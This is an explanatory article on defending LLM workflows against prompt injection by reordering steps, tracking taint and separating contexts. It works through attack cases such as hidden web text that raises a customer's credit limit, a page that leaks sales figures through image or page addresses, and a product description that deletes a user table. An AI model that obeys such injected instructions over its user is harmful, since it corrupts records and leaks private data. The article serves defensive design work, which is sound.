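# Reordering LLM workflows so untrusted data never reaches sensitive tools: when this works and when it fails

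## What problem does reordering solve, and where does the advice come from?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers often build software that calls an LLM several times in a row and also runs ordinary functions, such as a database query. When the developer sets the order of these steps in advance, the software is called a fixed workflow. Reordering is a security measure for fixed workflows. The developer moves the steps that could do harm ahead of the steps that bring in text from strangers.

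For example, a sales employee types a note saying that a customer, Hartwell Ltd, has moved to 12 Hill Street, and asks the software to update Hartwell's record and report what is new on its website. The workflow has three steps. In step one, the software downloads the web page. In step two, a model summarises the page for the employee. In step three, the model, with both the note and the page in its input, writes the new entry for Hartwell's record, and the software saves it.

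Now suppose someone has added a sentence to the page saying that systems that keep records on this company should also raise its credit limit to $500,000. The sentence could be white text on a white background so that human visitors don't notice it, as in an attack that Bhattarai and Vu (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. The model in step three receives this sentence alongside the employee's note. It may well write both changes into the record, and the software will save both. The attacker has not accessed the database or added a step to the workflow. The workflow makes the same calls as always, but one of them now includes the attacker's change.

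Swapping the steps prevents this attack. If the workflow first updates the record from the note alone, and then downloads and summarises the page, the attacker's sentence arrives after the record is saved. It can still distort the summary, but it cannot raise the credit limit, and the employee gets the same two results. The swap works because the new address was in the note. If the employee had asked for whatever address the website gives, the workflow would need the page to make the update, and no order would be safe.

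### Injection, context and taint

The planted sentence is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's wishes instead of its user's or developer's. Researchers call it indirect when it arrives in outside material, as it does here, and the user didn't plant it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an article on a report by the software security project OWASP, identifies the models' architecture as the root cause. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text reach the model as a single stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and nothing reliably marks which tokens are commands and which are data.

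Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed fragments of commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Bhattarai and Vu recall that parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels. An LLM receives both through the same channel. Developers put labels in the input to show where the system's instructions end and the user's begin, but the labels are tokens too, and an attacker can type them.

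The danger is also no longer confined to research. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists vulnerability records, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for agentic applications.

Everything a model receives when it produces its next output is its context. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write this out for an agent, a system in which the model itself chooses which tools to call, and when, in a loop. At step t the context is

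H_t = (s, t_u, a_1 … a_(t−1), o_1 … o_(t−1)),

where s is the developer's standing instructions, t_u the user's task, each a an earlier action of the model and each o an observation, meaning whatever a tool returned. If the observation at step t carries an injection, every context H_k with k greater than t carries it as well. The contexts up to and including H_t do not. Contamination runs forward only, and reordering exploits exactly that.

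A tool is any function outside the model that the workflow can call. An untrusted source is a step that brings in text an attacker could have written or altered, such as a web search or reading an inbox. A sensitive tool is one that does harm if misused, because it changes something, acts with someone's authority or sends data out. Engineers who trace data flow call a sensitive tool a sink. In the example, the page download is the untrusted source and the write to the customer record is the sensitive tool.

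A tool that sends data out is sensitive even if it changes nothing. The researcher Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Help Net Security explains that a single injected prompt can make such an agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

Taint is a mark on untrusted data and everything computed from it. The downloaded page is tainted, so the summary is too, as is any record entry that a model writes with the page in its context. Most tainted text is harmless. An attacker cannot remove the mark by rewording the text, because the mark depends only on where the text came from.

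### Why not rely on the model to ignore the attack?

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results on 1,810 curated attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, covering coding, computer use and tool use. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded at an estimated rate of 8.5%, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The two companies' figures cannot be used to rank Astra against Opus, because GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in the Opus 5 comparison rather than 27.0%. But the tenfold rise in Opus 5's rate between one attempt and 15 shows how much a low rate depends on the attacker giving up early. The rates are also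 averages, so a 2% rate could mean that attacks succeed easily in a few scenarios and never in many others. Even at 0.2%, a workflow that read 10,000 pages containing attacks would follow the injected instructions on about 20 of them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0% of 129 browser scenarios, and recalls that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The 0% applies only to those scenarios, and attackers who adapt are a harder test. He and colleagues trained agents specifically to resist injection, then attacked them with programs that used each failure to rewrite the attack, a method that can take hundreds of tries per task. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted injections, the attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the model.

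Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can reduce successful prompt injection attacks but cannot rule them out. Their theorem covers any system that feeds trusted and untrusted text to a model in one stream and decides from the content alone which parts are commands. They claim that for every such system, some attacker text has a non-zero probability of being treated as an instruction. The proof is only a sketch, and it depends heavily on the premise that attackers can fool any rule based on their own words. It also doesn't estimate the probability, which might be tiny. Still, their limited claim that training cannot rule out attacks is hard to dispute.

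A designer who wants to do more than lower the rate of successful attacks has to constrain the system around the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, however the model interprets it. Reordering is the simplest way to satisfy this principle for a given tool, because the tool finishes its work before the input arrives. However, plain reordering is not among the paper's six design patterns, and the advice itself comes from an engineering blog.

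### NVIDIA's four levels

*Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a post from the chip maker NVIDIA, recommends reordering. It is dated February 25, 2025 on the *AI Red Team* page, which covers the NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Martin Sablotny* page also lists it among the posts of Sablotny, a security architect at the company.

According to the post, an attack on an AI application needs a way for the adversary to get data into the system and a downstream effect for that data to trigger. Reordering the Hartwell workflow keeps both the web page and the database tool, but the tool is no longer downstream of the page.

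A designer can arrange this more easily when the system is more predictable, so NVIDIA sorts systems by how much control the model has over what happens next.

| Level | How it runs | Example | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: inference API | One request leads to one call to one model | A NIM microservice (NVIDIA's packaged model server) serving a single model | Standard API security |
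| 1: deterministic system | Several model calls run in an order that neither the user's input nor any model output can change | NVIDIA's blueprint for virtual screening in drug discovery | Trace the data flows by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data does not enter sensitive tools |
| 2: weakly autonomous system | A model chooses whether or how to make further calls, at decision points fixed in advance | NVIDIA's blueprint for a pipeline that retrieves company documents for a model to answer from | List the data flows, find those that may carry untrusted data, look for ways to isolate or sanitise it, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |
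| 3: fully autonomous system | The model freely decides if, when and how to call tools, and can revise its own plan | A blueprint for analysing vulnerabilities in software containers; the agent BabyAGI; agents that operate a computer | Trace taint while the system runs, sanitise untrusted data, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |

Sanitising data means stripping or transforming it so that it can no longer do harm. The post calls level 2 a "weakly autonomous system" where it defines the levels and a "bounded agentic workflow" where it lists the controls. The two terms mean the same thing, but the first is better because "agentic" could be confused with level 3.

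The fixed workflow in the Hartwell example is at level 1 and has only one path, which a designer can check by hand. At level 2 the paths branch but never loop back, so their number stays finite. For example, three decision points with two options each give at most eight paths. At level 3 the workflow can loop, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps could produce 5^10 sequences, nearly ten million, which is too many to inspect one by one.

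NVIDIA attributes the risk mostly to the tools, so a higher level is not more dangerous in itself. An autonomous agent with no sensitive tools can mainly misinform people, which may be bad enough, while a simple chain with access to payments can lose money. The post treats a tool as potentially sensitive if it acts for a user in a way that needs the user's delegated authority, or if it changes something physical. Examples include completing a purchase, sending an email, moving a robot and setting a thermostat. The level indicates how hard it will be for the designer to work out whether untrusted data can reach such a tool.

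In NVIDIA's usage, taint tracing means marking a run as having received untrusted data, and from then on either blocking every sensitive tool or asking a person to authorise it again. At levels 1 and 2, a designer can follow the taint before anything runs. At level 3, it can travel round the loop to any later component, and the post calls tracing in the general case "almost intractable". The post still recommends taint tracing for level 3, but in a version that marks the run when untrusted data arrives, so the software does not have to predict the data's path. The drawback is that, after the run reads one web page, every sensitive tool may need a person's approval for the rest of the run.

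### The two claims about order

NVIDIA's main concern is flows that pass through an LLM on the way from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. At level 1, the post recommends only reordering, saying "it's often sufficient to reorder the workflow." At level 2, it advises designers to remove risky flows where possible, sanitise those that remain, and add human approval where neither is possible. Level 3 systems "typically cannot be meaningfully rearranged to block untrusted sources to sensitive sink flows," so NVIDIA recommends sanitising data as it comes in and taint tracing if possible, with manual approval of every potentially sensitive tool as the last resort.

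The post qualifies both claims with "often" or "typically" and gives no figures for either. It reports no experiment testing them, and describes neither a workflow that NVIDIA's engineers rearranged nor a level 1 system in which rearranging failed. The evidence it offers is "early experience" with analysing and securing such systems in the field, which it cites for a related point, that the risk lies mostly in the tools.

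This matters less for level 1. We don't need an experiment to show that a completed action is safe from text that arrives later, because that follows from how a fixed workflow runs. But "often" is a claim about how many real workflows permit the swap, and nobody can derive that from first principles.

The level 3 claim is less settled. A developer cannot rearrange steps that the model has yet to choose, but this does not show that the tasks people give to agents require the model to choose steps as it goes. One could test this by counting how many of those tasks a fixed list of tool calls would solve.

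## Why does the order of steps matter?

When a model writes the new entry for Hartwell's record, anything in its context may affect what it writes, and nobody can reliably work out afterwards which sentences in the context did. NVIDIA therefore treats every model, tool and output downstream of untrusted data as untrusted. This follows from an old rule about how information moves through programs. The rule also shows which workflows a designer can make safe by reordering their steps.

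### How taint spreads through a context

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule in a form that software can apply. Every piece of data carries a label, either "trusted" or "untrusted". "Untrusted" is the more restrictive label, because it permits fewer uses. The join of several labels, written ⊔, is the most restrictive label among them. A model's output takes the join of the labels of everything the model received:

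label(output) = label(m_1) ⊔ label(m_2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(m_n),

where m_1 to m_n are the messages in the context and the descriptions of the available tools. For the Hartwell update, the two possible orders give:

- Update first: note (trusted) ⊔ instructions (trusted) = trusted
- Page first: note (trusted) ⊔ instructions (trusted) ⊔ web page (untrusted) = untrusted

The second result holds even if the model writes the same entry both times, because the label records what could have influenced the text. Before a consequential tool runs, the software checks the label and refuses the call if the label is "untrusted".

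Costa and colleagues concede that this may be too cautious. They point to a more permissive method that finds the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from only those messages. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model no longer receives the other messages.

### Denning's lattice and Biba's low-water mark

The rule comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), in which Denning wanted to stop programs from passing secret data into files that people without clearance could read. She gave every file, variable and user a security class. The class of a computed value f(a_1, …, a_n) is the join of the classes of a_1 to a_n, whatever the function f does. Denning had copying and arithmetic in mind, but the rule carries over to language models because a designer can apply it without understanding f.

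She also showed why consistent rules must make the class of a result at least as restrictive as the class of each input. Suppose a system forbids c := a because a is secret, but allows c := a + b. A programmer could set b to zero and run the permitted line to copy a into c. The least restrictive class that meets this requirement is the join, or least upper bound, of the input classes. An ordering in which any set of classes has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound is called a lattice.

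Denning proposed checking a program before it runs by tracing how data flows through its code. This gives the guarantee in advance and adds little or no overhead at run time. A designer who traces a fixed workflow by hand is doing the same kind of check. Both checks cover only the flows that appear in the program or workflow, so they miss any others that a faulty component can create.

Denning's paper is mainly about secrecy. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by K. J. Biba, turned to sabotage, and its "low-water mark" policy makes order matter explicitly. Each program s and each file o has an integrity level, il. After the program reads the file, its new level is

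il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

The program may then modify only files at or below its own level. Biba's report illustrates this with a program at the level Top Secret, which here measures how much damage tampering could do. One file is also at Top Secret and another is one level lower, at Secret. The program may write to the Top Secret file at first, but reading the Secret file lowers its level to Secret, and the system then blocks the write. The program can therefore do both only if it writes first. Biba takes a minimum where Costa and colleagues take a join only because he puts the most trustworthy level at the top and they put it at the bottom.

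Biba proved that intermediate steps cannot get around the policy. If one program reads a file and writes a second, another reads the second and writes a third, and so on, the level can never rise along the chain. This is because a program that reads something below its own level drops to that level, and no program can write above its own level. Likewise, repeatedly summarising a web page doesn't make it trustworthy.

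The report itself describes the policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior." A program can lock itself out of files it needs for its work, and the only way to recover is to restart it. An LLM has the same problem once a web page enters its context, and the remedy is again to start over with a fresh context.

Biba also described a strict policy that refuses the low-integrity read. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose something similar for databases. In their example, a merchant's description of a matcha tea contains an instruction to delete the table of users, and an agent asked to summarise the products reads the description and follows the instruction. Their policy drops every row containing unsanitised data before it reaches the model. This protects the table, but it would stop the Hartwell workflow from reporting on a website unless someone had sanitised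 the page. Under the low-water-mark policy, the workflow can do both jobs if it writes before it reads.

### What reordering can and cannot remove

An untrusted source can affect a sensitive tool through data dependence, where the tool needs the source's output to do its work, or through context influence, where the tool doesn't need the output but the model that writes the call has it in its context. Reordering removes only context influence. For example, the Hartwell web page has only context influence on an update written from the employee's note, but an update that takes its address from the page has a data dependence on it.

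A single tool call can need untrusted data for one argument but not for another. Costa and colleagues consider a request to read the top three emails and send them to a user as a Slack message. The message needs the text of the emails, so the send can't be moved before the read. The request already makes the recipient clear, but a basic agent writes the whole call with the emails in its context, so an instruction hidden in one of them could change the recipient as well as the text. To keep the recipient fixed, Costa and colleagues store the emails outside the context and have the model write the call with a variable name in place of the text. The attacker's words still arrive in the message, but they can't change who receives it.

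Some workflows can't be reordered. If one step downloads an invoice, the next extracts the amount and the third pays it, each step needs the previous step's output, so only one order is possible. NVIDIA claims that reordering is "often sufficient" at level 1, its level for fixed workflows, which it describes as a linear chain in which each output passes to the next step. Such a chain can be reordered only if some steps receive text they don't need, so NVIDIA's claim can hold only for those workflows.

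### When a safe order exists

None of these sources states an exact condition for reordering to work. The condition below is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

Take a fixed workflow in which all model calls share one context and the model writes the calls to the sensitive tools. A prerequisite of a step is any step that must run before it, directly or through steps in between. Call an order safe if it respects all the prerequisites and runs every sensitive tool before any untrusted source. Then:

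A safe order exists exactly when no untrusted source is a prerequisite of a sensitive tool.

If an untrusted source is a prerequisite of a sensitive tool, the source runs before the tool in every order the workflow permits. Its text is then in the context when the model writes the tool call, and joining the trust labels in the context makes that call untrusted.

For the other direction, suppose that no untrusted source is a prerequisite of a sensitive tool. Collect all the sensitive tools and all their prerequisites into one group. By assumption, the group contains no untrusted source. It also contains everything that its members need, because a prerequisite of a prerequisite is itself a prerequisite. The workflow can therefore run the whole group first, in any order that respects the prerequisites within it, and then run everything else. Every untrusted source comes in the second part, after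 the last sensitive tool has finished. ∎

For example, suppose the Hartwell workflow also looks up the customer's number before the update and emails a colleague afterwards to confirm the change. The sensitive tools are the update and the email. The group consists of these two and the lookup, and all three can run before the download and the summary. Now suppose the email must include the summary. The summary needs the download, so the email must run after the download and no order is safe for the whole workflow. The update can still run before the download, so reordering can protect one tool even when it can't protect all of them.

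The proof assumes that the context contains no untrusted data at the start and that no step is both an untrusted source and a sensitive tool. The first assumption fails if the employee pastes text from the website into the note. The second fails if a web search's query can carry private data out and its results bring strangers' text in. A workflow can still include one such search by running it after the other sensitive tools and before the other untrusted sources, unless something forces a different order. Reordering doesn't work with two such searches, because the model writes the second query with the first search's results in its context.

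### Separate contexts

The condition is weaker if each model call has its own context, containing only what the developer passes to it. The workflow can then download the page first without showing it to the model that writes the record.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) makes this precise with a small programming language in which a conversation with a model carries the join of the labels of all the messages sent in it. The command "fork" runs a step in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the result, with its own label. The command "clear" empties the conversation, but lowers its label only as far as the label of the decisions that brought the program to that point. If untrusted data determined whether the program would get there, the empty conversation starts out untrusted.

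With separate contexts, a sensitive tool is safe from an untrusted source if neither the tool's input nor the decision to run it depends on the source's data. It doesn't matter which runs first. This condition is easier to meet than the one for a shared context, because one step may have to come before another for reasons unrelated to data. Suppose company policy requires staff to archive a customer's web page before they change the customer's record. In a shared context, the policy rules out every safe order. With separate contexts, the workflow can safely archive the page first, because the model that writes the record never reads the page.

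It is easy to overlook that untrusted data can affect a sensitive step by determining whether it runs. Denning called this implicit flow. In her example, "if a = 0 then b := 0", b starts with a nonzero value, so anyone who later checks whether b is zero learns whether a is zero, even if the assignment never ran. Similarly, suppose a workflow saves the new address only if the web page shows that Hartwell is still trading. Whoever controls the page then controls whether the software saves the entry, even if its text comes entirely from the employee's note.

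Software that tracks trust labels can also miss the influence of untrusted data on a program's choices. Suppose a workflow sets a flag called "hold" if an untrusted page contains a notice that the company has closed, and saves the record if the flag is not set. When the page has no such notice, the workflow never touches the flag. A tracker that marks only the variables a program writes to will leave the flag trusted. It will then treat the save as trusted too, even though the page's content determined whether the save happened. Denning described this problem in 1976 and credited the underlying program to Fenton. Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL, a recent defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs.

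A strictly fixed workflow has no branches, which removes most of this problem, but steps can still fail. If the archiving step crashes and stops the run, the owner of the page can block the update by taking the site offline. Garby and colleagues' main theorem makes the same exception, guaranteeing that untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted results except by affecting whether the program finishes. They checked the proof by machine, but it covers only programs written in their language. A developer who separates contexts in ordinary code has to make sure that nothing leaks between them.

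### Six orders of reading, browsing and sending

The safe-order rule is the same for all sensitive tools, but tools that send messages outside carry two risks. An attacker can influence the message, and the message can leak private data. Reordering sometimes prevents the leak even when it can't prevent the attacker's influence.

Suppose a run has three steps: P reads private data, U reads untrusted text, and E sends a message to someone outside. Each step runs once, all three steps share a context, and the model writes the message. The six possible orders have the following outcomes.

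| Order | In the context when the model writes the message | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | Private data and untrusted text | Steer the message and put private data in it |
| UPE | Private data and untrusted text | Steer the message and put private data in it |
| UEP | Untrusted text only | Steer the message, but without private data |
| PEU | Private data only | Nothing to the message, which has already gone |
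| EPU | Neither | Nothing to the message, which has already gone |
| EUP | Neither | Nothing to the message, which has already gone |

PUE and UPE both allow a leak, but UPE can be worse. In UPE, the model reads the attacker's text before the private data is fetched, so if the model writes the query for that data, the text can influence which records it requests.

The available orders depend on what the message needs to contain. If it needs private data but nothing from the web, PEU works. If it needs web text but no private data, the designer can choose UEP. An attacker can then still write a misleading message to a client, but the message can't include the company's files. If it needs both, only PUE and UPE are left, and reordering can't help.

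PEU protects the message from the attacker, but it doesn't ensure that the recipient is allowed to see the private data. Costa and colleagues handle this with a second kind of label, which lists who may read each item. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. The software blocks a message unless everyone who will receive it is on its list.

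The table also assumes that the model's final answer can't leak data. In all six orders, the context contains both private data and untrusted text when the model writes that answer. NVIDIA mentions plugins that render Markdown, a simple formatting language, as one route for stealing data. If the chat window automatically loads images, all six orders leak, because the attacker can use the untrusted text to tell the model to include an image whose web address contains the private data. Loading the image sends that data to the attacker's server.

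### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agents. It lists three things an agent may be able to do: [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities within a session. An agent that needs all three, and can't start a new session with a fresh context, should not run autonomously and needs, at a minimum, human approval or some other reliable check.

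In Meta's hypothetical example, a spam message makes an email assistant forward the inbox to an attacker. Any one of three restrictions would stop the attack: the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, it works without sensitive data, or it sends mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

The basic rule counts properties and ignores the order of steps. The reordered Hartwell workflow reads a stranger's page, has access to the customer database and changes a record, so it has all three properties and breaks the rule, even though the page arrives too late to affect the record. Counting properties is easier than tracing the order of steps, but it rules out some safe designs.

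Meta does allow an agent to change configuration within a session, so the order of steps matters. In its example, an agent starts with [A] and [C], so it can browse the internet but has no access to internal data. It then switches permanently to [B], losing the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. This switch is a one-way lock, a control outside the model that disables a tool for the rest of the run. This is the UEP order in the table. Web text may have influenced what the agent sent while browsing, but the agent gets private data only after it can no longer send anything.

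The example mentions disabling only communication, but [C] also covers changing state. If the agent could still edit internal records after the switch, web text in its context could steer those edits. To follow Meta's rule, the lock must also block state changes.

The opposite switch would protect more. An agent could start with [B] and [C], finish its updates and messages, permanently lose [C], and only then gain access to the web. In this order, PEU, no attacker's text is present while the agent can act. Meta doesn't describe this version, but it leaves readers to infer other safe switches by asking whether an attack could still complete the path from [A] through [B] to [C].

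Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", but its post describes hypothetical agents and reports no tests of the rule or the switch. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, such as when a user approves a warning without reading it.

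## How do you reorder a fixed workflow?

NVIDIA recommends reordering fixed workflows but doesn't explain how. The procedure below follows from the safe-order rule but hasn't been tested. Under that rule, reordering can protect a sensitive tool if and only if none of the tool's prerequisites is an untrusted source.

1. List every step, with what it reads and what it changes or sends.
2. Mark the untrusted sources and the sensitive tools.
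3. Draw an arrow to each step from every step whose output it truly needs, or that must come first for some other reason, such as company policy.
4. Follow the arrows back from each sensitive tool to collect its prerequisites.
5. If a sensitive tool has no untrusted source among its prerequisites, move it and them to the front.
6. Clear the context, or start a separate one, wherever a step would otherwise receive text it doesn't need.
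7. Check every path that remains, both from untrusted sources to sensitive tools and from private data to the outside.

### A weekly report

In this hypothetical example, a workflow at a bicycle maker runs every Monday and sends the managers a report on last week's sales and on what competitors are doing. Its five steps run in the order shown and share one context.

| Step | What it needs | What it does | Mark |
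|---|---|---|---|
| S1: fetch | A list of competitors' websites | Requests pages from the sites and downloads them | Untrusted source |
| S2: summarise | The pages from S1 | A model summarises the pages | None |
| S3: query | The developer's question about sales | A model writes a query and the software runs it on the internal sales database | Sensitive tool |
| S4: merge | The summary from S2 and the figures from S3 | A model writes the report | None |
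| S5: email | The report from S4 and a fixed list of recipients | The software sends the report | Sensitive tool |

The database query counts as sensitive even though it is only meant to read data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. The attacks they list include extracting, changing or destroying data, and using so many resources that the server crashes. A read-only account would prevent changes to the data, but the model could still fetch records that nobody asked for.

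The database query might need to be marked as an untrusted source as well as a sensitive tool. If the database stores text that customers typed, such as delivery notes, a query can bring untrusted text into the context even though the database is internal, as with the merchant's product description in the example from Summers and colleagues. The weekly report avoids this problem because its sales database contains only products, dates and amounts.

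Drawing the arrows takes the most judgement. One way to check whether a step needs an earlier one is to imagine that the earlier step returned a blank page. The query doesn't need the summary, even though it currently runs after the summary and has it in its context. If the summary were blank, the model could still write the query, because the question about last week's sales is the same whatever the competitors' websites contain, but it couldn't write the full report. The arrows therefore run from fetch to summary to merge to email, with a separate arrow from query to merge. If the managers instead wanted sales figures for whichever models a competitor had just discounted, the query would need the summary and would have to stay where it is.

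The query doesn't depend on any other step, so it can run first. The email depends, directly or indirectly, on the merge, the summary, the query and the fetch. Because the fetch is an untrusted source, the body of the email is tainted in every possible order.

The arrows allow only three orders, with the query before the fetch, between the fetch and the summary, or after the summary. Only the first keeps the web pages out of the model's context when it writes the query, so the new order is S3, S1, S2, S4, S5.

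### Protecting actions and protecting secrets

The move can expose the sales figures, because they are now in the context while the workflow fetches the web pages. This does no harm if ordinary code downloads the same addresses every week. But if a model picks the addresses, because the pages worth reading change, the first page it opens could contain an instruction to open another address on the same site with last week's sales total added to the end. Requesting that address would send the total to the competitor's server. This couldn't happen in the original order, because the workflow fetched the pages before it had any sales figures.

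Running the sensitive step first keeps strangers' text from influencing it, while running the outside step first keeps secrets from leaking through that step, because there is nothing to leak yet. The weekly report needs both protections, and none of its three orders provides both when the steps share a context. If the query runs first, the fetch can leak the figures, and if the fetch runs first, a web page can change the query.

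Some research systems for agents write the two goals as separate rules. *SPIDES* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a web browser. The first rule requires that neither the context nor the tool's input contains untrusted information, and it protects consequential actions such as transferring money. The second requires that everyone who would receive the information is allowed to read it. A tool that only sends data out may run if either rule is met, because the system can trust a decision to send that no attacker influenced, and if an attacker may have influenced it, the data can still go only to authorised readers.

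If we treat the query as a consequential action and each page request as sending data, the software blocks a step that the weekly report needs, whichever order we use. If the query runs first, it passes, and so does the first page request, because no untrusted text has arrived yet. The second page request fails both rules, since the context now contains a stranger's page as well as sales figures that the stranger isn't allowed to see. If the fetch runs first, every page request passes because there is no private data to leak, but the query fails.

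Other systems concentrate on one of the two goals. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) checks sequences of tool calls as well as single calls, since network access may be fine for a weather query but unsafe after the agent has read sensitive local data. With its full set of rules, it classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, and performance fell substantially without the rules about combinations and about whether tools behave as declared. The test is small, but the rule about combinations matters here because it could block the reordered report for making web requests after reading sales data. Reordering a workflow to protect an action may therefore trigger a control that someone else installed to protect secrets.

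The weekly report can't use Meta's one-way switch, which puts the outside step first, because it has to send an email at the end.

*Conflux* (2026) proposes having software choose the order, which it calls "exposure planning". Reading data from an additional party can only reduce the set of actions an agent may take, so the planner can schedule the reading of an untrusted document after a sensitive action, or open the document in an isolated branch. It prefers plans with fewer new parties, sensitive reads, irreversible effects and branches. The paper's security theorem doesn't cover the planning, but the system checks each action against the context when the action runs, so a bad plan should lead to a refused action and not to a breach.

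### Giving the web steps a fresh context

An isolated branch also solves the weekly report's problem. The developer runs the fetch and the summary in a fresh context that contains the list of websites and the instructions for summarising, but no sales figures. The query runs in a separate context that contains the question about sales, but no web pages. Instructions hidden in a web page then can't put sales figures into a web address or change the query.

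A fresh context means a new model call whose input the developer assembles from scratch. Many chat programs send the whole conversation with every call, so a developer who reuses that code will send the sales figures to the model that browses. With separate contexts either order is safe, but keeping the query first still makes sense because it takes no extra work and protects the query if somebody later merges the contexts by mistake.

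In the final check, no path now leads from the web pages to the query, or from the sales figures to the page requests. The sales figures still reach the email, as the developer intended, so someone should confirm that every recipient is allowed to see them. Content from the web pages also still reaches the email, through the summary and the merge.

That last path is the remaining risk, because when the model writes the report, its context contains both the real sales figures and a summary that a competitor may have influenced. If an injected instruction survives the summarising, it could make the model change a figure, add a link to a fake login page, or leak the sales total through the web address of an image. It can't add a recipient, because the software takes the recipient list from the developer's code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same risk in an assistant that emails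 today's schedule to the user's boss, where an injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the body of the email.

The developer can reduce this risk by using ordinary code to paste the sales figures and the summary into separate parts of a template, as plain text with no images or active links. No model then receives both, so a web page can't change the figures or send them anywhere. The summary can still contain a competitor's lies, and the managers lose any commentary connecting it to the figures, such as a remark that sales fell in the week a competitor cut its prices.

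### Two published patterns that depend on order

Two of the six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present for isolating untrusted data work largely through the order of steps. In the action-selector pattern, a model reads a request and picks an action from a list prepared by the developer. The software runs the action, and the result never goes back to the model. Some actions can be templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in. Any untrusted text that the action retrieves arrives after the model has made its last decision, so an injection in that text can't influence the model's choices.

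One of the paper's case studies is a furniture retailer's customer service chatbot, which answers questions about products and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. Its information comes from inside the company, so the main danger is the customer's prompt. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting a prompt that makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and leak it through a link or an image. Or a customer might make the chatbot say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

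If the retailer uses a classifier to reject prompts that aren't about furniture, an attacker can get an unrelated question through by adding a question about sofas, because the classifier makes one decision for the whole prompt. The action-selector version uses a list of permitted requests. The software turns the customer's prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and checks whether it is close enough to a permitted request. If so, the software carries out that permitted request and sends the customer the result.

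Attackers can still manipulate the embedding, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume every request on the list is safe to carry out. Whether that is true depends on what the retailer lists. If the list includes cancelling an order, a malicious prompt that a customer pastes in could cancel an order they wanted.

The retailer gives up flexibility in exchange. The chatbot will reject a reasonable request if it doesn't resemble anything on the developers' list. The model also can't read a result and explain it, so a customer who asks why a refund is smaller than expected gets only the refund record. Summers and colleagues complain that such design patterns in general restrict agents to predefined database queries, so developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This matters less for a fixed workflow, because its developer has already decided what each step will do.

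The context-minimization pattern deals with untrusted text that arrives first. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for the latest offers. The software then deletes the customer's prompt, including the discount instruction, from the context before the model writes its reply.

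At the furniture retailer, this pattern lets the model summarise or format a result before the customer sees it, which the action-selector doesn't allow. The model receives the result and a sanitised version of the customer's request, but not the original wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list no drawbacks of this design in the case study, but the model can't respond to anything the sanitised version leaves out, such as a second question or a request for simpler language.

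Deleting the prompt also doesn't remove its effect on the query. The model wrote the query with the prompt in its context, so a malicious customer can influence which records come back, and those records are still tainted under the taint rule. The pattern is therefore much safer if the query can return only current offers or the customer's own orders than if the model can query the whole database.

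### Software that finds risky paths

One person can trace a five-step workflow by hand, but a company with hundreds of workflows may prefer static analysis, in which software examines a program's code without running it. Several recent tools search the code of LLM applications for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive operations.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, built a tool for workflows much like the weekly report. GitHub Actions runs a developer's steps automatically when something happens in a code repository, such as someone opening an issue to report a bug. Some of these workflows now call models, and in a public repository the issue may come from a stranger. In one example, from OpenAI's Codex repository, the workflow inserted each new issue's title and body into a prompt and asked a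 model to choose labels. A script then applied the labels, so whoever opened an issue could influence what the script did.

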